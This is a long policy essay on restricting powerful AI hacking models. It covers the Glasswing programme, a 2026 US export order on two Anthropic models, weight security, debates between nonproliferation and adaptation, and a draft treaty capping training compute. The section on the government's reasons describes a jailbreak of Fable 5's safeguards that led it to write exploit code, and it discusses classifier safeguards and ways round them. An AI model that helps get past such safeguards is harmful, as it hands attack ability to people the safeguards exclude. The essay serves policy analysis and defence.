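Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. That is an average of about 200 each in eight weeks. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed. It described checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck, because the model found them faster than people could deal with them. Until someone installs the patch for a flaw, an attacker could still find that flaw with another model.

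On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. Glasswing's 200 or so partners are at most about one in a thousand of that number. The programme also protects people outside the partner organisations, because Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital with an old, badly configured network benefits little when Apple fixes a flaw in its own products.

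### Two versions of one model

To let more people use such a model, Anthropic needed safeguards that would block attacks but allow ordinary work. On 2 June it announced that it had not made good enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

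Fable 5 had several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It also put classifiers between the user and the model to block requests and answers related to attacks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would usually still reach something harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and users complained about it.

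The US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

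Government testing of this kind was voluntary. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The order also told security agencies to work out how to evaluate AI risks and to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary the process is, given what the government did ten days after the signing.

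### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to another country or letting any "foreign person" use it, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no end date, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

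Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Even checking logins would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into their own software, where a foreign employee may use it without knowing, and automated agents can pass requests on to it.

Access returned in stages:

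| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | the public | a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | nobody | nobody |
| 26 June | nobody | approved American organisations |
| 1 July | the public | approved American organisations |

### The government's reasons

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but it did not give the facts behind this. Press reports and Anthropic's later account trace the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The White House then became concerned about China's access, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

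This concern was reasonable on its face. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so anyone who removed enough of them would have a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Ten days before the order, the company had said that nobody yet knew how to make strong enough safeguards. The developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open-weight one, can also turn it off while a government investigates and turn it back on if the alarm proves false.

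The administration also says Anthropic failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This is hard to check. Reuters' source close to the company said the administration contacted Anthropic on the day of the order, which would have left it only hours to satisfy the government. But the complaint may refer to how Anthropic had treated Amazon before then.

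Some people suspected a political motive, because the administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history may have made officials less patient, but they probably did not invent the problem, since the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

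### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

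Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users, no company could release a new frontier model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent process and requires technical grounds.

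More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had tested them all by the same standard, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

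Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says they could all produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, on the examples in one report, and the government has not published its own evidence. The tests also cannot show what else a skilled attacker might have got from Fable 5 by developing the technique further.

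Both sides lacked an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell access to AI models and would prefer not to have them withdrawn. A government would probably want to set the threshold for action itself.

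### How the controls came off

On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the list included major American companies and government agencies.

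The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is unclear from his statement what test the model had passed.

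Besides a filter, the government got promises from Anthropic to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. The commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its main product was under an export ban. When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for it.

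### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for particular products from then on. Normally BIS publishes a rule that applies to everyone. BIS had sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer.

The letter relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

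The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq why this use of the two powers was new. Export law applies to goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, but the June letter treated the model itself as the controlled item and did not identify what the model was needed to develop, produce or use.

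The letter also treated access as an export. Under American law, an engineer in California who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office has made an export to China, known as a deemed export, even though nothing has crossed a border. But the colleague learns what is in the blueprints, whereas someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since.

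The government might reply that a model's answers can themselves be dangerous. If a model writes a working exploit for a foreign intelligence officer, export law might reasonably cover that exploit. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. That reading would support controls on some answers or some users, but it is harder to see how it supports a licence requirement for a Canadian lawyer who wants a contract summarised. The military intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which BIS used such grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

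Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided whether the order was legal.

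Congress has not settled the question either. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to items that export law already covers. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. It would help the government argue that access can be an export, but officials would still have to show that a model is the kind of item the law covers.

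Even without the new law, BIS claims a similar power over remote access in its November 2026 rule on rented chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule also lets BIS send individual companies is-informed letters about exports to particular people or places. If someone challenges the rule, a court may answer part of the question Legion raised.

The is-informed letter is one of the few tools fast enough for the timing problem. The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas it needed four years to write a rule about rented chips. It could act quickly because it did not publish a standard or ask for comments, but without a published standard, other developers could not tell what would get their own models banned. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models above a stated level of ability into an existing temporary export category for new technologies, so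 that companies would know the threshold in advance.

### What the restrictions bought

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The first open-weight one, GLM-5.3, came sooner, in August. It roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, though probably not at long attacks on whole networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been among the strongest hacking models since April, but it was closed and OpenAI could monitor its users. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about four months before anyone could download a model that was as good at building exploits.

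Those months were useful because the partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first two, and GLM-5.3's users cannot exploit, on an updated machine, any flaw the partners fixed before August. Their value depends on the number of patches, which Anthropic has not published, and on how many people installed them. Defenders would have found some of the flaws without the programme, since they had other models.

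The June order achieved much less. It kept Fable 5 from potential attackers for 18 days, and Anthropic used most of that time to work on a filter for one technique. Approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks of that period, and others lost it for longer. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber defences of American allies. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that the US government cannot turn off, such as a Chinese open-weight one. The order's more lasting benefit may be the early testing that Anthropic promised, if the government has enough skilled staff to make use of it.

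Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while barring a Japanese hospital. It made more sense for keeping the model from a rival state, but it still relied on checks that a foreign intelligence service can often evade with a borrowed identity. Glasswing approves organisations one by one, which is more precise but slow, and leaves out most people with a good reason to use the model.

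### OpenAI's staged releases

OpenAI placed similar limits on its own models. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company said it limited the release at the government's request, called this a "short-term step", and said such government reviews were not sustainable.

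OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in September, after deciding that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. It planned to let paying customers use the model for most purposes, with safeguards to block advanced hacking requests, and to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. It said it would widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

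This is much the same as the arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Millions of people can use such a model for ordinary work, which they could not do with Mythos Preview, but the model behind the filter is still dangerous, and anyone who gets past the filter gets at least some of the dangerous ability. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public avoided that risk but also withheld everything else the model could do.

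### Stolen weights

A developer can enforce these limits only while nobody else has the weights. Someone who stole the Mythos 5 weights could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and an export order would not stop them.

The usual scale for protection against such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It describes five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before:

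| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | up to $1 million |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | the top priorities of the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

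RAND's advice includes keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them. RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

Anthropic does not claim to be near the top of this scale. The security standard it adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and has kept in a similar form since, is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most company insiders. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends about level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. Both documents describe goals, and outsiders have had little chance to test whether the companies meet them. By these standards, a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence operation,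 the danger Lutnick's letter cited, might be able to steal Anthropic's model outright.

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre is one practical defence against the theft of a model's weights. A thief could copy 1.4 terabytes of weights in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 13 days, giving security staff much more time to notice. The cap would hardly affect customers, because the text of an answer is tiny compared with the weights. It does not stop an employee who can reach the disks. It also works less well if the weights are stored in many places, and Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service.

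No leading American developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, though a company might not notice one. There have been smaller breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and read about its technology, but apparently did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral had given the weights to an early customer, and its chief executive said that one of that customer's employees had leaked them. Glasswing's partners can use Mythos but do not have its weights, so a disloyal employee at one of them could misuse the model or share a login, but could not publish it.

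## The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal and the case for adaptation instead

Limits on who may use a closed model, such as those on Mythos 5, stop working when someone publishes or steals an equally capable one. Some people conclude that governments must find a way to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists indefinitely. Others expect this to fail and would use the time before an ability spreads to build defences, an approach they call adaptation or resilience.

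### Three controls against rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an unusually detailed case for denying AI that could help with weapons of mass destruction to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper gives no date for ending the controls.

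The plan in "Superintelligence Strategy" begins with compute security, which means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officers would inspect data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and officials would verify that old chips were scrapped rather than resold. Firmware could stop a chip from connecting to unapproved chips, or disable it unless its provider regularly renewed its authorisation. These controls go well beyond the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

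Information security would protect model weights and research ideas. Companies would give fewer employees access to the weights and vet those employees more thoroughly than the law now allows. This security, roughly level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, is meant to stop terrorists, and employees who might leak a model out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers in most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than such a state to make biological weapons. They therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

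"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "AI security" for model safeguards and identity checks. A virologist could apply for access to model capabilities that an anonymous user would not get. Governments would have to test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Developers would not need a licence, since best practice changes too fast for regulators to write it down. But the law would presume them partly liable if someone used their model to cause significant harm.

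"Superintelligence Strategy" is better known for its deterrence proposal, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. That proposal concerns the intentions of great powers, while the paper's nonproliferation plan concerns what terrorists are able to do, and a government could adopt either without the other.

The weakest part of the nonproliferation plan is its reliance on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. This correlation is a good reason to watch who can train a frontier model, but a terrorist group could download an open-weight one instead. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calls compute alone "an increasingly limited proxy for AI risk". Filters and identity checks do not help with open-weight models either, so the plan depends mostly on the agreement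 about releases, which would have to include China.

### Proliferation by default

Choussat argues in a series of essays on the forum LessWrong that AI capable of helping with weapons will spread unless governments intervene early. Expertise is often the main obstacle to a biological weapon or a cyberattack, according to his *AI and Cheap Weapons*, and the price of AI that can supply it keeps falling. Expert advice does little, by contrast, to reduce the cost of enriching uranium. Companies can also develop AI that helps with weapons without intending to, since a company that trains a model to test its customers' networks for weaknesses has also trained it to attack them.

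Choussat wants mandatory screening of models, export controls and better information security now, while a few developers and countries still produce all the frontier models. Governments could then tighten these measures as AI improves.

He and Hendrycks and colleagues both use Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that AI advice could have made a failed group far more deadly. The cult's history does not clearly support this, since Aum also struggled with practical and organisational problems. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long path that also includes obtaining materials, testing the agent and releasing it (*Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, 2026). The argument about falling prices is stronger for hacking, which involves few physical steps.

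### Toner's reply

Toner accepts most of the case for denial. She agrees that AI may soon make very harmful attacks much easier, that some groups would try them, and that society cannot reliably stop them. She disagrees only with the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the right response.

Her main reason is that matching a fixed capability takes fewer and fewer chips. At the rates of improvement considered earlier, a training run that takes 100,000 chips at first would need fewer than eight after three and a half to nine years. Inspectors would therefore have to intrude on more and more innocent people, and would still become more likely to miss someone breaking the rules.

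Many advocates of open-source AI stop at this point. Toner does not, because the attacks would be just as dangerous whether or not controls could prevent them. She would use the adaptation buffer for large defensive projects, such as:

- teaching the operators of power and water systems what attacks to expect, and helping them change their security practices
- building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software
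- planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack
- developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens
- stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open release for a limited time or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. The second gives defenders more time without withholding anything. In 2025, soon after OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The trial with 153 novices that summer found no clear benefit from AI, so the warning may have been early. An early warning does little harm if it leads a government to buy masks, but more if it leads a company to withhold a useful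 model.

Her argument does not apply to frontier controls, such as chip export limits aimed at the largest clusters. She doubts that firmware controls would stop terrorists but thinks they might help verify a US–China agreement on advanced AI. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

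Toner also concedes that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." This is a better argument for slowing frontier development than for indefinite denial, since faster progress may also make a dangerous model cheaper to copy sooner.

### Brittle controls and growing powers

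In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose several layers of protection, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. That reply is good for closed models, where an attacker has to get past identity checks, refusals, filters and monitoring, but poor for open-weight models.

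Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about government power. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not responsible for it, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The export order against Anthropic did all three. They expect such measures to grow as capabilities advance, and they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. Choussat also expects controls to tighten, but he sees that as an advantage. The American government has also loosened controls recently, however. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule and soon lifted the order on Fable 5.

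Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent for resilience. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The comparison is also limited because the older tools mostly find flaws, while a model like GLM-5.3 can also build the attack.

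They explain that governments still neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and owners, whereas a president acting alone can impose a control on a few companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that the effort to restrict models may divert money and political attention from improving the systems that attackers target.

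### A worked example: an attack on the power grid

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework of avoidance, defence and remedy to a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure. A simple calculation shows how the three work together:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a region faces 20 attacks a year on its power grid, one in ten succeeds, and each success causes a five-day blackout. The region would then spend ten days a year without power.

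To avoid attacks, governments could agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and could watch for intruders in critical systems before they strike. If this halves the number of attempts, the expected loss falls from ten days to five. To defend against the remaining attempts, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and could share warnings. If this halves the share of attempts that succeed, the loss falls to two and a half days. To remedy the damage, engineers could practise restarting the grid. If this halves the length of each blackout, the loss falls to one and a quarter days, an eighth of the original. Backup generators in hospitals would make those days less dangerous.

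None of these measures has to work perfectly, and the operators do not need to know which model the attackers used. But the calculation is about averages, so it is much less reassuring where a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

Tse and colleagues argue that the same open-weight model can pose an acceptable risk in one country and an unacceptable risk in another, depending on how resilient each society is. Because anyone can download the weights anywhere, a developer who accepted this argument would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

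### Whether defences can be ready in months

Some defences can be set up in time. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in two months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent.

Installing the fixes takes longer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, for example when a system cannot be shut down to update it. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The measured lag of four to eight months may therefore be enough time to patch a browser but not a water company's systems.

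Adaptation in biology has been slower still. Toner suggested DNA synthesis screening in 2025, when she thought the buffer had already begun. The new American rules take full effect more than two years later, in October 2027. So adaptation can also come too late, often because it depends on the same slow governments that would have to set up a nonproliferation regime.

Partial adaptation is still more useful than a partial ban on releases. A hospital that updates its network is safer even if others don't, whereas one developer who publishes a dangerous model can undo the restraint of all the others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends resilience partly because other forms of governance may be inadequate or take a long time to mature.

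### Whether better models protect defenders

Defenders might keep ahead by using newer models than attackers have. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders start with an advantage because they outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He also notes that AI has been good at tricking people for a few years without revolutionising attackers' methods. In his view, the effect of new abilities depends on who adopts them, how, and how fast.

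Adoption has to be very thorough, however. A network might have 100 flaws that last year's model could exploit. Its owner uses this year's model to find them all, then fixes 95. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining five would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only one flaw left, the chance would be 50 per cent. The owner found every flaw in both cases, so the difference comes from how many were fixed. A second layer of security, such as keeping the most important machines on a separate network, would help with the flaws the owner did not fix.

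Safeguards can also keep defenders from using the better model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their filters wrongly flagged the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Many of these companies have a commercial interest in keeping open weights legal. The identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose might solve Hugging Face's problem without releasing any weights, if a company could get approval before an emergency.

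*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against relying mainly on faster defensive technology because peace comes from statecraft more than from innovation. Bernardi and colleagues' proposal to prosecute attackers across borders fits this view, since it depends on diplomacy rather than on any AI model.

### Cyberattack and biological attack

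The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same AI system can favour attackers in one application and defenders in another.

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Most victims can recover, although a long power or water outage could kill people. Withholding hacking ability hinders the many people who need it for defence.

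A biological attack takes more physical steps than hacking, so defenders have more chances to intervene early. But if the attack succeeds, the pathogen can spread by itself, and many viruses have no cure. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, avoidance is the strongest part of adaptation to biological threats, and defence and remedy are weaker. Far fewer people need a model that can help engineer a dangerous virus, so withholding that ability harms society less. The case for lasting restrictions is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking.

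It may already be late for restrictions on the models, though. RAND's researchers found that the open-weight models they tested were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. RAND's team recommends combining both approaches:

- limit access to dangerous information through safeguards and managed access
- keep attackers from getting the DNA and other materials they need
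- detect misuse early
- respond quickly to an attack and identify who was responsible, which may also deter others.

Only the first of these depends on controlling models. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on releasing AI models with expert-level virology skills would strengthen it, and the other three would still help if the ban failed.

### Agreement on short delays

Most of these writers would accept a short delay before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Toner explicitly favours one. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. Choussat, and Hendrycks and colleagues, want more than a delay, but a delay would serve their purpose too. The main exception is Saxe, who would make hacking abilities widely available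 in closed models straight away, with monitoring to catch abuse, and would also release more open weights.

When the delay ends, Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the ability locked away, while Toner would expect it to spread and rely on the defences built in the meantime. GLM-5.3's release has largely ruled out locking away the ability to build software exploits. Even before that release, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seemed to have given up on keeping powerful hacking AI from malicious users, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). The question is less settled for biological weapons, because nobody has shown publicly that an open-weight model gives a novice enough help to make one.

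## A draft treaty to cap AI training, and how it could be verified

Denial and adaptation both deal with dangerous models that already exist. States could instead agree not to build such models. The most detailed proposal for this, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would ban large training runs worldwide until people know how to make more capable AI safe, which might take decades. Inspectors could already find most of the chips the ban would cover, but reliable ways to check what the chips are doing probably need several more years of work.

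### Members and limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think developers are not on track to control such a system, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Readers who consider the danger remote will think the treaty gives up too much, because it forgoes the benefits of better models along with the risks.

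The United States and China would join first and form the Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to bring in nearly every other country through persuasion, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries alone would gain perhaps two years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty with China, but it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

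The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report of code and data, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
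| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models. The draft sets a lower limit for further training because the weights of many existing models are public. Governments cannot stop people from running these models but might stop them from making large improvements.

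Any group of connected chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. Owners could keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Factories could continue making AI chips under supervision, but members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. The treaty text gives members 120 days to register every such cluster, but according to an appendix, registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take until the second year.

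A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory, because the council acts by consensus and they are initially its only members. The other country would still have its own intelligence services, and a refusal would warn it of possible cheating.

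Violators and non-members would first face sanctions or visa bans. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. A country may leave with 12 months' notice (the NPT requires three), but it must first hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT despite the consequences. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

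### How long an illegal training run would take

The limit of 16 chips and the limit on training work together, because a small cluster needs a long time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, it performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Sixteen chips would then take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations (10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) seconds). Scher and colleagues assume half the 8-bit speed, or about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which is more favourable to someone cheating.

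| Chips | Time at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per chip | Time at 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in two to four weeks. Getting an explanation and then access to the site could take six days, even if the council agreed immediately. At the faster speed, inspectors would arrive in time only if somebody noticed the cluster in the first six days of the run.

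The limit on improving older models is weaker. Sixteen chips, which nobody would have to register, could perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations in two and a half to six months. This matters because further training can add a lot of ability, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Why the draft also restricts research

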